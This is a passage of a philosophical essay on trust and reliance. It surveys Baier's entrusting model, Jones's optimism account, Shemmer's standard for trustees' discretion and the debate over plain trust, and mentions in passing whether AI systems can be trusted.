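# Trust as the Expectation of Care: Baier, Jones, Hawley and Carter, and Whether Artificial Agents Can Be Trusted

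## Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they depend on for something that matters to them. A patient trusts a surgeon, a child trusts a parent, and a traveller trusts a passer-by who gives directions. Philosophers ask what trust consists in, when it is reasonable, and who or what can properly be trusted. The modern debate began in 1986, when the moral philosopher Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* of "a strange silence" about trust in her tradition. Aquinas had written on faith and hope in God, Locke on trust in governments, and many people since Hobbes on contracts, but she found no general account of the morality of trusting.

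One of Baier's first examples is a stamp collection. Suppose its owner goes abroad for a month and leaves the albums with a neighbour. She is the truster and he is the trustee, which here means the person trusted, not a legal administrator of property. She relies on him, in that she plans on the assumption that the albums will be safe. She is also vulnerable to him, since the access that lets him keep the albums dry would also let him sell the best stamps. Baier thought everybody was in this situation, because nobody can look after everything she cares about by herself, and the people best placed to look after something are also best placed to ruin it.

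Even a neighbour who wishes the owner well can fail her by storing the albums under a leaking pipe. Carolyn McLeod accordingly holds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* that a truster has to accept being vulnerable and rely on both the trustee's competence and his willingness. The trustee also needs some freedom. If the owner fits a camera above the albums and checks it every hour, she may still be relying on the neighbour, but past some point she no longer trusts him.

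Leaving the albums with him also doesn't show that she trusts him. As Cogley points out in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, people hand things over for many reasons, and one is that they have decided to take a gamble. An owner who fears for her albums but has a plane to catch leaves them with the neighbour just as a trusting owner does, but the two regard him differently.

### Disappointment and betrayal

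Richard Holton held in a 1994 paper that to rely on something happening is to plan on its happening, which one can do while having doubts. Many others have adopted this definition. It doesn't require the thing relied on to have a mind, so people can rely on chairs, bus timetables and the weather, and they do so every day.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley (d. 2021), whose work on trust is among the most widely discussed since Baier's, illustrated what such reliance lacks with an example that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Someone relies on a shelf to support a vase, and the shelf gives way. It would be reasonable for that person to feel disappointed but not betrayed, however much the vase cost. If the neighbour sells the stamps, though, the owner has every reason to feel betrayed, even if the stamps were worth less than the vase.

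We can rely on people, as we rely on things, without trusting them. In Baier's best-known example, Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Baier also gives the examples of the blackmailer, the kidnapper and the advertiser, who all depend on how other people will react but don't trust them. Reliance can also continue after trust is lost. Once someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may have no choice but to go on buying there, and they may count on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards, even though they no longer trust.

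A pair of cases in Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* shows the difference between trust and reliance more clearly than the Kant example does. In the first, a colleague walks past a lecturer's door every day at five minutes to noon, and the lecturer starts using this as the signal to go and teach. One day the colleague does not pass. The lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. In the second, the colleague had promised to knock and forgot. The consequences for the lecturer are the same in both cases, and the lecturer may have been equally confident in both, but it makes sense to feel betrayed only in the second. The difference between trust and reliance therefore cannot simply be how likely the other person is to do what we expect or how much is at stake.

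Pettit and Baier draw the line between trust and reliance in different places. Pettit (2004) also uses the Kant case, with the washerwomen of Königsberg in place of the neighbours, and agrees with Baier that it involves reliance without trust. But he says the same of much of our everyday dependence on drivers, doctors and police officers, whereas Baier lists drivers and doctors among the people we trust with our bodily safety. Their disagreement is a reason to be wary of treating the distinction as obvious just because it is obvious in extreme cases like Kant's.

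The betrayal test also needs care, because it concerns the feeling that would be reasonable, which may differ from what the truster actually feels. People can get angry even at shelves. Baier says cautiously that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". The weaker phrase suits small cases such as a stranger's careless directions, for which "betrayal" is a strong word. What philosophers call therapeutic trust may be an exception to the test. For example, parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while thinking that he may well abuse their trust, hoping that treating him as responsible will make him more so. McLeod suggests that if he does misbehave, the parents are more likely to have grounds for disappointment than for a sense of betrayal. It seems best to treat a warranted sense of betrayal as strong evidence that trust was present, and to leave open whether every case of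 trust carries the risk of betrayal.

### Ropes, cars and the word "trust"

Outside philosophy, people use the word "trust" more freely. They trust an old car to start in the cold. Climbers trust a rope, as Nguyen observes, and speak of betrayal when a ladder collapses under them. An airline can even "trust" that its passengers have enjoyed their flight, an example Cogley uses to show how many different things the word can mean.

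According to Nguyen, everyday talk of trust blurs two attitudes together, and Baier proposed to refine it by reserving the word for one of them. He reports that philosophers who work on trust now find it bizarre to say that the ground betrayed someone, and he thinks this is because they have spent too much time with their own theories.

It is easy to confuse the question of whether there are two attitudes with the question of which one should be called "trust". The case of the promised knock is good evidence that there are two, and it would be even if English had no word for either. Which one deserves the name depends partly on what one wants the word for. Someone who studies what people owe each other will want a notion that excludes ropes, while someone who studies how people come to stop checking their tools may want one that includes them. Nguyen thinks there are at least two forms of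 trust and does not ask anyone to give up the narrower notion. Paul Faulkner also recognises two, one of which is little more than reliance with a prediction attached. So when a philosopher declares that nobody can trust a machine, the claim may depend partly on how the philosopher uses the word "trust", and not only on facts about machines.

### Some terms

Trust usually has a limited scope. The owner of the stamps may trust her neighbour to water the plants but not to look after her daughter. Philosophers call this three-place trust, because it relates a truster, a trustee and a third item. They write it either as "A trusts B to do X" or, following Baier, as "A trusts B with C", where C is something A values. Two-place trust is trust in a person with no particular task in view, as when someone says of an old friend "I just trust her". Most authors treat the three-place form as basic, but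 some disagree. McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, mentions Karen Jones's view that three-place analyses miss a basic kind of trust, one that terror often undermines.

Trust is also different from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the truster, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. Othello trusted Iago, who was not trustworthy. A scrupulous accountant is trustworthy even if every client suspects her.

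The verb "expect" has two senses. A teacher may expect *of* her pupils that they do the reading, while expecting *that* half of them will not. The first is a normative expectation, a view about what they ought to do that gives her grounds for complaint if they fail to do it. The second is a predictive expectation, or forecast, which is the only kind Kant's neighbours had of him.

### What a definition of trust has to do

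Writers on trust have set several requirements for any definition of it. Some can be traced to a particular author, while others emerged during the debate.

1. A definition should separate trust from reliance. This is Baier's demand, and the standard trap is the confidence trickster, who counts on his victim's kindness without trusting her. Definitions that get Kant and the shelf right can still let the trickster in. Some theorists do not try to meet the demand at all. On what Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge the risk of relying on them to be low, and the trustee's reasons for coming through do not matter.

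2. It should explain betrayal. Baier raised the matter, and Holton went further and made a readiness to feel betrayed part of trust itself. But noting that betrayal is fitting does not yet explain why. One wants to know what it is about the failure that makes the feeling reasonable, and the answer should not prove too much: as Jones objected to Holton, a trustee may fail by pure accident, and then betrayal seems the wrong response.

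3. It should leave room for distrust. Hawley pressed this point in 2014, having noticed that philosophers had treated distrust as an afterthought. Distrust is more than the absence of reliance. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, or on friends to buy champagne five days a week, to take two examples from the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, and it would be strange to call either attitude distrust. Nor, on most accounts, is distrust just the absence of trust, since one can have neither attitude to a person in some matter. It can also hurt. A colleague who learns that someone left her off a project because she was busy will probably not mind; if the reason was groundless distrust, she will.

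4. It should cover infants and strangers as well as adults who can make agreements. Baier thought that moral philosophers had modelled trust on contracts, which suit articulate adults of roughly equal power. An infant trusts its parent without any idea of an agreement, so she required that a definition not demand concepts or abilities that a small child lacks. At the other end, people fall asleep on trains among strangers, and soldiers who raise a white flag trust the enemy not to shoot. These cases pull in opposite directions. The infant depends on the parent for nearly everything and can put none of it into words, while the passenger could describe her situation perfectly well and wants hardly anything from the man in the next seat.

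5. It should fit with an account of trustworthiness. No single author seems to own this demand, which follows from the way the two notions are linked: one hopes that the people one trusts are trustworthy. If trusting someone means counting on a certain motive, then a trustee who acts reliably from another motive should turn out to be dependable and yet not, in that matter, trustworthy. A theory that implies this has to be willing to accept it.

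6. It should say which things one can trust. Baier allowed for trustees that are "natural or artificial", and Jones wrote in 1996 that one can rely on machinery but trust only agents, again "natural or artificial". Both had firms and public bodies in mind when they wrote "artificial", and neither was talking about AI systems. Even the case of groups is in dispute. Hawley herself was sceptical about trust in them, because, as Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups*, she doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies there. With AI the gap between theory and usage is wider. Viehoff (2023) sets the fact that people talk of trusting AI systems beside the fact that the leading philosophical accounts start from trust between persons, and define it as reliance grounded in some further attitude of one person to another.

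McLeod assumes that trust in institutions or robots makes sense only if it shares the important features of trust between people. That is a reasonable place to start, but whether such trust makes sense then depends on which features are important, and the theories disagree about that.

### The rival answers

Baier holds that to trust is to rely on another person's good will. In Jones's early work, trust is a kind of optimism about the other's good will and competence, together with the expectation that the thought of someone counting on her will move her to act. Jones's later work drops good will and requires only that the trustee take someone's counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. On Russell Hardin's account, the trustee looks after the truster's interests out of self-interest, because he wants to keep the relationship going. Hawley objects that this account has trouble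 explaining distrust, an objection that *Trusting What Ought to Happen* takes up. For Holton, trust is the truster's stance of treating the other as a responsible person and being ready to feel betrayed by her. For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment, whatever her motives. J. Adam Carter defines trust by the condition for its success, which is that the trustee takes care of things as entrusted. Nguyen adds another form of trust, relying on something without stopping to question it, which a climber can have towards a rope.

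## Baier: letting someone take care of what one values

Baier's first definition of trust follows from her contrast between trust and reliance. If trusting someone means depending on her good will, the truster is exposed to the limits of that good will. Baier therefore calls trust "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and adds in brackets that a lack of good will counts too. The truster leaves the trustee in a position to do harm and is confident that she won't.

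"Accepted" here doesn't imply that the truster decided anything. Baier allows for trust that is unconscious, and for trust that the trustee doesn't want or has never noticed. *Proper* trust, for her, must survive both people becoming aware of it, and the trustee must have had some chance to turn it down. Trust can be reasonable without proof of good will, as long as the truster has no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

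Baier defines trust by its risks, even though people gain so much from it, because they mostly learn what they were trusting others with after something has gone wrong. She also thinks that trusting need not have a purpose. People can trust a friend for years without trying to gain anything by it, even if they do gain.

This is only a first approximation, since "good will" and "ill will" are vague. To make these terms more exact, Baier looks at the different things that people leave within one another's reach. These include goods that nobody could have alone, such as conversation and chamber music.

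### Entrusting without the formalities

Baier follows Locke in modeling trust on entrusting. She defines trust more fully as letting other persons, including firms and nations, take care of something one cares about, where taking care of it involves some discretion. In this model, A trusts B with C, and one can always ask what C is. Baier admits that the model will distort some cases, where it is hard to find a definite C, but she expects it to help more often than it hinders.

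People normally entrust something deliberately and with some formality, as when a client signs papers at a bank. Trust seldom begins that way. It usually "grows up slowly and imperceptibly", so a man who has always trusted his brother could not name the day he started. Baier therefore drops the formality and the deliberate choice from her account of trust as entrusting. She keeps the idea that what the truster hands over has limits, and that the trustee has some freedom within them.

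This second definition omits the words "good will". By the end of the paper, Baier describes trust as reliance on other people's competence and their willingness to look after the things one has left with them. Competence is now a separate element, and a willingness to look after something in particular has replaced general friendliness towards the truster. The objection that a confidence trickster also relies on good will is aimed at the first definition, and it is less clear that it applies to the later ones.

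### What discretion does

The change matters because the first definition misses some failures of trust. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He bears nobody ill will and may be very fond of the family, but he has still acted in an untrustworthy way. The parents let him in to look after their child for an evening, and he used that access to make a decision about the nursery that was still theirs to make.

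Much the same goes for a friend who hears about someone's troubles in confidence. She should listen and keep them private, but she should not try to remove their cause without asking, because she has been told about another person's affairs, not asked to manage them. Adrian Piper, in *Baier's Hume*, a chapter of a longer work on rationality and the self, gives the example of a secretary whose job is to retype a manuscript but who also edits it for style.

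Baier finds the limits harder to draw in the case of strangers. Suppose a reader looks around a lonely library, decides that the few people there are harmless, and goes in among the stacks. She trusts them with her immediate peace and safety. That involves more than leaving her alone, since she would be grateful if one of them shoved her out of the way of falling books. But it doesn't include her long-term safety. Baier imagines a second stranger who grabs the reader from behind and sincerely explains that she wanted to teach her to be more careful. The reader would want to know what business that was of the stranger's. "Take care of" has to have a very weak sense here, but Baier would rather stretch the phrase than explain all trust as trust that others won't interfere. A separated parent who leaves a child with the other parent trusts that person to do much more than not interfere with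 the child's development.

A reader for the journal *Ethics* suggested to Baier that trust does not always involve discretion, since a child whose parent sends him to post a letter has none. Baier replied that the authorities seal mailboxes in Washington on Inauguration Day, and regularly after dark in parts of Manhattan. The parent is trusting the child to do something sensible if he finds the box shut, such as bringing the letter home, and not to leave it on top or wander across the city looking for another.

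With adults the discretion is wider, and people benefit from it. Normally a postman should not read the mail, even a postcard. Baier had known postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns who did, and announced the news as they handed it over. Because they took an interest, they also knew when she had moved and brought her letters to the new address without being told. A postman who took the same interest could also have used what he read for blackmail. We also let surgeons and plumbers decide how to put things right, because we don't know enough to tell them.

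This also makes abuse of trust easy to hide. A surgeon who has been careless, or worse, can say that the operation called for a difficult judgment and that she made it honestly. Her patient can't easily show otherwise and may go on trusting her, which gives her the opportunity to harm him again. Baier concludes that the special risk in trusting is harm that one hasn't noticed yet. So when we trust people to use their discretion well, we also trust them not to mislead us about how they have used it.

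Baier thinks that trusters need tact rather than suspicion, including tact about whether there is anything to forgive. The more freedom a trustee has, the less clear it is what counts as letting the truster down, and a relationship in which one side never forgives and the other can't bear criticism will not last long. But a tactful truster may be overlooking either a well-meant mistake or a cleverly disguised betrayal, and the two can look alike to her. Taking away the trustee's discretion would remove this danger, along with most of the good. Piper, summarising Baier's wider writings on trust, mentions a husband who has left a standing order with his bank to send flowers on his wife's birthday, so that she can count on getting them every year without his having to remember.

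### What to do when the instructions run out

Baier shows that a trustee's freedom has limits, but she gives no rule for finding them. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, thinks that every theory of trustworthiness has this gap. He describes someone who agrees to mind her friends' baby for two hours and tells them that she has to catch a train half an hour after that. The two hours pass, and the parents do not come back or answer the phone. She could miss an important meeting, leave the baby with a new neighbour, or take it to London. Telling her to act from good will doesn't settle what she should do, and neither does Hawley's advice to honour the spirit of one's commitments, which rules out little beyond obvious wrongs such as selling the baby.

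The parents could not have prevented this by giving fuller instructions, because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. A catch-all rule would not help either. Suppose Limor gives Deedee a package to deliver and tells her to bring it back if, for any reason, she can't deliver it. Then someone attaches a time bomb to it, and Deedee has just enough time to return it before it explodes, so following the rule would put Limor in danger.

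Shemmer considers five standards for such situations and offers counterexamples to four of them.

1. *Anything goes.* Limor, in Tokyo, asks Deedee, in Jerusalem, to buy an expensive bouquet and take it to Samir. On the way Deedee hears that Samir has died. The florist has gone out of business, and the flowers would not survive the trip to Tokyo. She throws them away and goes to the cinema. She has broken no instruction, explicit or implied, but she could have given the flowers to Samir's children, and Limor will think her untrustworthy.
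2. *Complete as much of the task as possible.* An employee has to buy four pastries for four important guests, and the only bakery in town has three left. To bring three would offend somebody, so it is better to bring none.
3. *Do what morality requires.* In *The Godfather* Michael Corleone sends Al Neri to kill a rival. Suppose that a police car turns up and Neri can't do it. Morally, he ought to give up the murder and report the plan, but this would hardly be keeping Corleone's trust.
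4. *Do what is best for the truster.* Limor is ill and asks for yogurt with three per cent fat. The shop has only fat-free and five per cent. Deedee knows that Limor dislikes the fat-free kind and buys it anyway, for her health. Shemmer thinks that this fails Limor even if Deedee is right about her health.
5. *Do what the truster would have wanted done,* for the sake of her original aim, if she had thought about the situation.

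He defends the last of these. It explains why most of the others are appealing, since people usually want a job half done rather than not done, and usually care about morality and their own health. It also explains why those standards fail when the truster doesn't care about these things.

A truster might want far too much, as when Deedee agrees to drive three miles and discovers that the address is forty miles away. Shemmer answers that her refusal doesn't count against her if she would also have refused at the start, had she known everything she knows now. That hypothetical refusal has to make sense given her own concerns and must not come from prejudice against the truster. How much is too much therefore depends on the trustee. A petty criminal who collects protection money but would never hurt anyone doesn't betray his boss by declining to break a shopkeeper's nose, but a henchman who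 enjoys breaking noses can't make the same excuse.

A truster may also want something foolish. Dora is already drunk when she gives Frieda her car keys to look after until the end of the party, and by the end she is drunker and wants them back. Shemmer concludes that a trustee should correct the truster's wishes only in the ways the truster, at the time of entrusting, would have wanted them corrected. He rejects the simpler rule that Frieda should do what a more sensible Dora would have wanted, because of a second case. Edmond has lost Cyrano's flamboyant love letter on the way to Roxane and has to improvise. The simpler rule would let him deliver the message in boring prose, on the grounds that a better Cyrano would have toned it down, but Cyrano would want to sound like himself. Dora, Shemmer says, would probably want Frieda to overrule her when her life was at stake. But if Dora was reckless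 enough when she handed over the keys to want them back even when drunk, it isn't obvious that she would have wanted anyone to overrule her.

On Shemmer's view, a trustee has less freedom than Baier's examples suggest. There is nearly always a fact about what the truster would have wanted, and the trustee has leeway because she can seldom be sure what it is. Shemmer calls this epistemic discretion. He denies that trustees have normative discretion, which they would have if no standard fixed what they should do. The plumber is an awkward case for Shemmer, because a householder typically has no opinion, even a hypothetical one, about which tool the plumber should use. She simply wants him to use his judgment. Shemmer replies that a plumber who uses his judgment is still doing what she would have wanted. That is true, but the plumber still has a real choice of means, which is the sort of choice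 Baier had in mind.

Shemmer's standard is even harder to apply to infants. Nobody can say what a baby would have wanted its mother to do if it had deliberated, let alone how it would have wanted her to correct its wishes. Shemmer notes that the person who sets up a trust is often not the one who benefits from it, and that a carer instructed to look after someone should go by that person's interests. But a baby who trusts its mother is both the one who sets up the trust and the one who benefits. His standard seems to suit trusters who already have a point of view, whereas Baier wanted an account of trust that also covers those who don't yet have one.

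### Infants, power and contracts

Infants are about as vulnerable as human beings can be, whether they trust or not. Yet nearly all of them show some trust, if only by accepting milk and letting someone come close enough to give it. Baier thinks that some of this trust must be innate. Trust is easy to destroy and hard to start, and if people began life distrusting everyone, it would be a miracle that they ever stopped. So she thinks we need to explain how people lose trust, or extend it from one person to another, rather than how they first come to trust.

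When a child is old enough to ask why she should trust her parents, Baier thinks the best answer is that they want what she wants. Her health and happiness are goods to them because they are goods to her, especially if they love her. They may disagree with her about bedtimes, but she has no reason to suspect ill will. Love is not strictly necessary for this trust, since a child who feels less loved than her brother can still see that her parents care about her success, perhaps out of pride or a wish to carry on the family name, and can trust them in that respect.

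This kind of trust resembles trust in God, the one relationship between very unequal parties that philosophers had discussed at length. Baier thinks the comparison has done harm by making trust look like submission to those in power, which self-respecting people would want to outgrow. And unlike God, parents can be hurt. Their child's power over them is insignificant at first but grows, and they may eventually need looking after themselves.

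It is hard to see any contract here, even on the parents' side. They don't look after an infant in return for care in their old age. If they learned that they or the child would die within ten years, their duties in the meantime would stay the same. As Piper explains, this means one can't reconstruct trust from voluntary acts and consciously accepted risks, so Baier starts from trust that nobody chose.

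Adults can't choose to trust either, at least not directly. If a stranger says "Trust me!", the natural reply is to ask why. Baier agrees with Hume that promises are an ingenious way round this difficulty. Someone who makes a promise stakes her reputation on it, and other people can then decide to trust her within the limits of the promise, even if she has no particular affection for them. A contract also states exactly what each side has to do and what it will owe if it doesn't, so it suits strangers who are wary of one another. But because they risk little and can't hope for much, Baier calls trust in the other party to a contract a limit case of trust, not the standard case that philosophers had taken it for.

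Baier also argues for this with cases of trust between adults. When the municipal plumber comes to clear her drains, she trusts him to do whatever is necessary and safe. She could not list the permitted methods unless she were a plumber herself, and it would not occur to her to make him promise not to blow her up. If he planted explosives in the basement over a private grudge, she would not sue him for breach of contract. People who make promises also need to use discretion in keeping them. Nobody would call Shylock trustworthy, though he kept strictly to his agreement. Baier says that she would feel let down by a friend who left his suddenly sick mother alone to help her move house because he had promised, and that she would accept no more promises from him.

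Baier also suggests why philosophers missed all this. Most of the great moral theorists were men who had little to do with women as adults, and they modelled morality on the cool dealings of free and equal strangers, like the members of a men's club who want to read *The Times* undisturbed. Making a contract required something to trade and the standing to trade it. For much of history wives and slaves had neither, although their husbands and masters trusted them with the children and the cooking. Baier admits that these claims need more defence than she gives them. Her main point doesn't depend on them, since the cases of the plumber and the infant are hard to explain as contracts whatever the theorists' lives were like.

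### Whether plain trust comes first

In *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, Faulkner (2015) argues that three-place accounts such as Baier's reverse the order of explanation. He holds that people trust each other to do particular things because they already trust each other, or because they are simply trusting.

Faulkner begins with ordinary language. A woman who says she trusts her sister doesn't mean that she trusts her to do everything, and no list of tasks captures what she does mean. If she trusts her sister, there must be something she trusts her to do, but she may trust a courier to deliver a parcel without trusting him in general. Faulkner then turns to distrust. English speakers don't say that X "distrusts Y to" do something, which suggests that distrust is an attitude to a person. And when someone loses trust that had been in the background, they become distrustful rather than neutral.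 For example, a girl who leaves her diary on the desk presumes that her parents won't read it, and once she can no longer presume that, she distrusts them.

In another of Faulkner's arguments, a man with a plan from which no good will come asks a friend for his car keys, and the friend refuses. If being trustworthy meant doing what one is trusted to do, the friend would have failed him, but Faulkner thinks that refusing is the trustworthy thing to do. He quotes Knud Ejler Løgstrup, who wrote that trust involves a demand for love, "not for indulgence". Shemmer could agree that refusing is trustworthy, but only if the man would have wanted his friend to stop him. Faulkner's test is whether the friend does the right thing. Al Neri is therefore a problem for Faulkner, who seems bound to say that Neri could have been trustworthy by going to the police.

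His last argument uses Baier's own requirement against the three-place form. On the usual accounts, to trust someone *to do* something, one has to consider her point of view, for example by thinking that she sees one's dependence or has taken on a commitment. An infant can't do this, but it can have a simple confidence in its mother. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton (2017), quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also compare trust with love. Hardly anyone would try to explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for this or that, and they suggest that trust may be similar.

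Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, replies to Faulkner point by point. Faulkner had described three-place trust as a mixture of an attitude and an act of relying, which made the pure attitude look more basic. Noonan points out that he can trust a shopkeeper to deliver reliably to his customers without buying anything from him. If three-place trust can also be just an attitude, nothing prevents the simpler forms from being built out of it. Whether Noonan trusts his son depends on whether he trusts him to do the things that matter in the context, such as those that affect the family's well-being. To distrust the postman is to believe that he has a commitment to deliver the mail and to doubt that he will keep it, perhaps because he is afraid of the dog. Noonan also imagines a father who refuses to give his wayward son the car keys. The father remains trustworthy because one of his commitments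 is not to help his son into danger.

These replies are convincing as far as they go, but Noonan's treatment of infants is a problem for Baier. He says that an infant trusts its mother as a dog trusts its master to feed it, in that it believes the food will come. By his own account, this is only what philosophers call mere reliance. Baier could not accept that, because she thinks all other trust grows out of infant trust. But she may not need to, because Faulkner and Noonan are arguing about trusting someone to *do* something, whereas her formula is about trusting someone *with* something. A baby who takes its mother's milk is letting her look after it, and can do so without any thoughts about her motives or commitments.

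The comparison with love is not decisive either. One can deny that trust is like love in this respect or, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, point to an adequate definition of plain trust. Hawley defines it as relying on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have.

Baier made a concession to the other side in 1986. She wrote that there are people we would not trust with anything, and that we don't reach this view by considering each of our valuables in turn. With some enemies, she added, it is safer to fight to the death than to raise a white flag. She said that the "ghost" of plain trust haunted her account and should continue to. Perhaps plain trust and trusting someone with something are useful for different purposes. The stamp owner's trust in her neighbour may well fully explain why she left the albums with him. But to say what would count as letting her down,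 we have to know what she left. Likewise, we need a C, the thing entrusted, to say what was wrong with painting the nursery.

### A moral test

Baier rejects the assumption, made by most writers on trust before her, that trust is good and that betraying it is wrong without some special excuse. Conspirators and exploiters do better when they can trust each other, and for people at the bottom of an unjust arrangement "judicious untrustworthiness" may be a virtue. She therefore wants a way to tell decent trust from corrupt trust, and she tests one on a traditional marriage in which a husband with most of the power leaves the care of the children to his wife.

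At first, both parents want the children to do well. They disagree about some details, and he sensibly defers to her, as one would to a plumber. Then he begins to suspect that she is raising the daughters to overthrow patriarchs and the sons to reject his values. This undermines his trust because he has found out that her concerns conflict with his and that she is prepared to sacrifice his, even though she may love the children very much.

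It may still be rational for him to trust her if he is confident that her other motives will prevail. Suppose she would lose her home and children if he found her out, and she still has some sympathy for his aims. He can go on trusting her while watching her more closely. His reliance on her would cease to be trust only if fear alone kept her in line, and then he would be sensible to leave her almost no discretion. It is sensible for her to do what he expects as long as what he could take from her matters more to her than anything she could gain by deceiving him. If she does deceive him, she needs to hide it well.

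A marriage could last for years with each spouse ready to harm the other if they could get away with it. Both would be acting sensibly, but Baier says something in the marriage would be "morally rotten". She tentatively proposes the test that a decent trust relationship need not depend on the truster's threats or on the trustee's success in hiding breaches of trust. More generally, she says, trust is bad to the extent that either person relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance.

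To apply the test, we imagine that each spouse learns what the other has been relying on. The wife learns that her husband has been counting on her fear, or on her failure to notice that he exploits her. According to Baier, this should begin to cure her of both and give her a motive to stop being trustworthy. The husband learns that his wife has been counting on his gullibility, and becomes less gullible. If each had instead relied on the other's love, or on a shared concern for the children, finding this out would do no damage and might strengthen that love or concern. Some cases could go either way. A good-natured person may not mind that others count on her good nature, particularly if they are good-natured too, but someone who learns that everybody depends on her generosity and nobody returns it may well stop being generous.

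Baier allows exceptions to this test. Police work depends on some people being afraid, and security services depend on the public not knowing certain things, but this need not make trust in them corrupt. She also sees that the test assumes people normally have enough pride to resent being used. If they don't, she admits, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" will pass. This is a serious weakness, because it makes the test least reliable where oppression has been most successful. A wife thoroughly trained to serve, for example, might be touched to learn that her husband relies on her devotion, and would go on serving him as before.

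A reader for the journal also objected that Baier had brought the contract back in, since asking whether a relationship could survive full disclosure looks much like treating it as an agreement and reading out the terms. Baier answered that contractarians have no monopoly on such tests and that she applies hers to something different. A contract makes explicit the services each party will provide, and the usual theory assumes that both are self-interested. She leaves the services as vague as they are in life and assumes nothing about motives. She tests whether each person's reliance on the other's state of mind, which contracts don't mention, could survive disclosure. She does concede that her test borrows from contract law, which does not uphold contracts made through fraud or under duress, and extends the idea behind that rule to trust in general.

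Baier worried more about other problems with the test. It considers people two at a time, although whom a person can trust depends on whom else she trusts or distrusts. It also suits relationships of medium length, and is of little use for judging trust between strangers in a library or generations who will never meet. Trust between an infant and a parent could pass the test in principle, but the infant cannot apply it.

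Finally, applying the test may itself damage trust. Baier calls trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. A couple who could have learned everything at once without harm might not get through the months of questioning needed to find it out. Baier suggests using the test only where there is already some distrust. But people who wait to apply it until they are suspicious are betting that the arrangements they live under are just, which she calls a very risky bet.

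## Jones on goodwill and optimism

Baier's fuller definition of trust leaves out the words "good will". Karen Jones restored them in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), where she described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill. She took this optimism to be closer to an emotion than to a belief. Cogley criticised her account but thought it the best in the literature.

According to Jones, we trust someone when we are optimistic that her goodwill and competence "will extend to cover the domain of our interaction with her", and we also expect that she will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". Suppose a couple trust their friend Ruth to look after their small son for an evening. They are optimistic that she means well by them and can get a child to bed. They don't have to think she would be good at managing their savings, which is outside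 the domain.

Jones includes competence in her definition because kindness can't replace it. She remarks that the incompetent "deserve our trust almost as little as the malicious". McLeod adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the skills we count on include moral ones, such as knowing what it means to be honest or caring. Ruth will need some of these moral skills if the boy wakes up and asks whether his parents are getting divorced.

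It is less obvious why Jones thinks trust also requires the couple, who are already confident of Ruth's goodwill, to expect that their counting on her will move her. One of Jones's reasons is that people sometimes resent other people's trust. A woman who resents a colleague for starting to count on her for lifts to the station doesn't mind his thinking that she is nice, so his trust must involve more than a good opinion of her will. Jones also points out that we can expect reliable benevolence from people we don't trust. A philanthropist who helps whoever needs it most might well agree to babysit, but she would leave as soon as a needier family rang, and it would make no difference to her that the couple had planned their evening around her.

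Ruth doesn't have to put the couple's dependence on her above everything else. She can cancel if her father has a heart attack. But on Jones's account, they would not be trusting her if they thought she would always take their dependence into account and always find something that mattered more.

### How optimism affects what people notice

Jones wrote that trusting is "more like hoping than like predicting". She was drawing on philosophers who hold that an emotion is partly a way of interpreting things. Someone who resents her neighbour, for example, may see him as a manipulative exploiter, and then it is hard to get her to attend to evidence that he isn't one. Jones thought that trust has a similar effect, but in the trusted person's favour. Her example is Othello, who can't see that Iago means him harm, although anyone less biased towards Iago could.

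Suppose £300 goes missing from the cash box of a gardening club, and a member accuses the treasurer, Martin, who was alone with the box on Sunday. Martin goes red and says he would rather not talk about it. Helen, who trusts him, remembers that three other people have keys. She thinks he has gone red because the accusation humiliates him, and that he may be keeping quiet to protect someone. Owen, who distrusts him, sees a guilty man avoiding a question. Owen also notices Martin's new bicycle, which Helen has seen but thought nothing of. When Martin puts £300 of his own money into the box, Helen thinks he is being generous, and Owen takes it as a confession.

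Helen and Owen know the same facts, and neither has made an obvious mistake in reasoning. But Helen's optimism has already affected which facts strike her and which explanations occur to her, so she never weighs Martin's honesty against the red face and the bicycle. We might expect her to do so if trust were simply a belief that he is honest. Jones says that such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make" and counts this among the dangers of trust, since it allows others to fool us. Owen, meanwhile, risks never finding out that Martin was innocent.

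In *Trust, Distrust, and Affective Looping* (2019), Jones described how trust and distrust reinforce themselves. An emotion changes how we interpret another person's words and actions, and the interpretation then seems to justify the emotion. Owen's suspicion makes the repayment look like a confession, which makes him more suspicious. Other emotions contribute to the loop, since fear and contempt tend to drive out trust, while esteem and empathy tend to drive out distrust. Loops can also run through groups, since Owen will find it easier to stay suspicious if the people he trusts agree with him. Jones used this to explain why trust and distrust resist counter-evidence, and why trust can suddenly turn into distrust. If Helen catches Martin in one lie that she can't explain away, she may reinterpret the red face, the silence and the bicycle in a single evening.

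Cogley accepts that trust biases people in this way, but he denies that this makes it an emotion, because beliefs can bias us as well. He mentions the halo effect, the tendency to let a general opinion of someone influence our judgement of their particular traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike found it in officers' ratings of their soldiers, where a soldier rated well or badly on one trait tended to be rated similarly on others. Perhaps Othello simply believed that Iago was honest, and this belief had a halo effect.

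Cogley is right that the bias alone doesn't settle the matter. But one of his examples is that we credit people we find likeable with other good qualities, and liking someone isn't clearly a belief. Jones could also cite people who have the belief without the bias. After twenty years of clean accounts, an auditor may be sure that Martin is honest and still check his receipts as neutrally as anybody else's. We would naturally say that the auditor thinks Martin is honest and that Helen trusts him.

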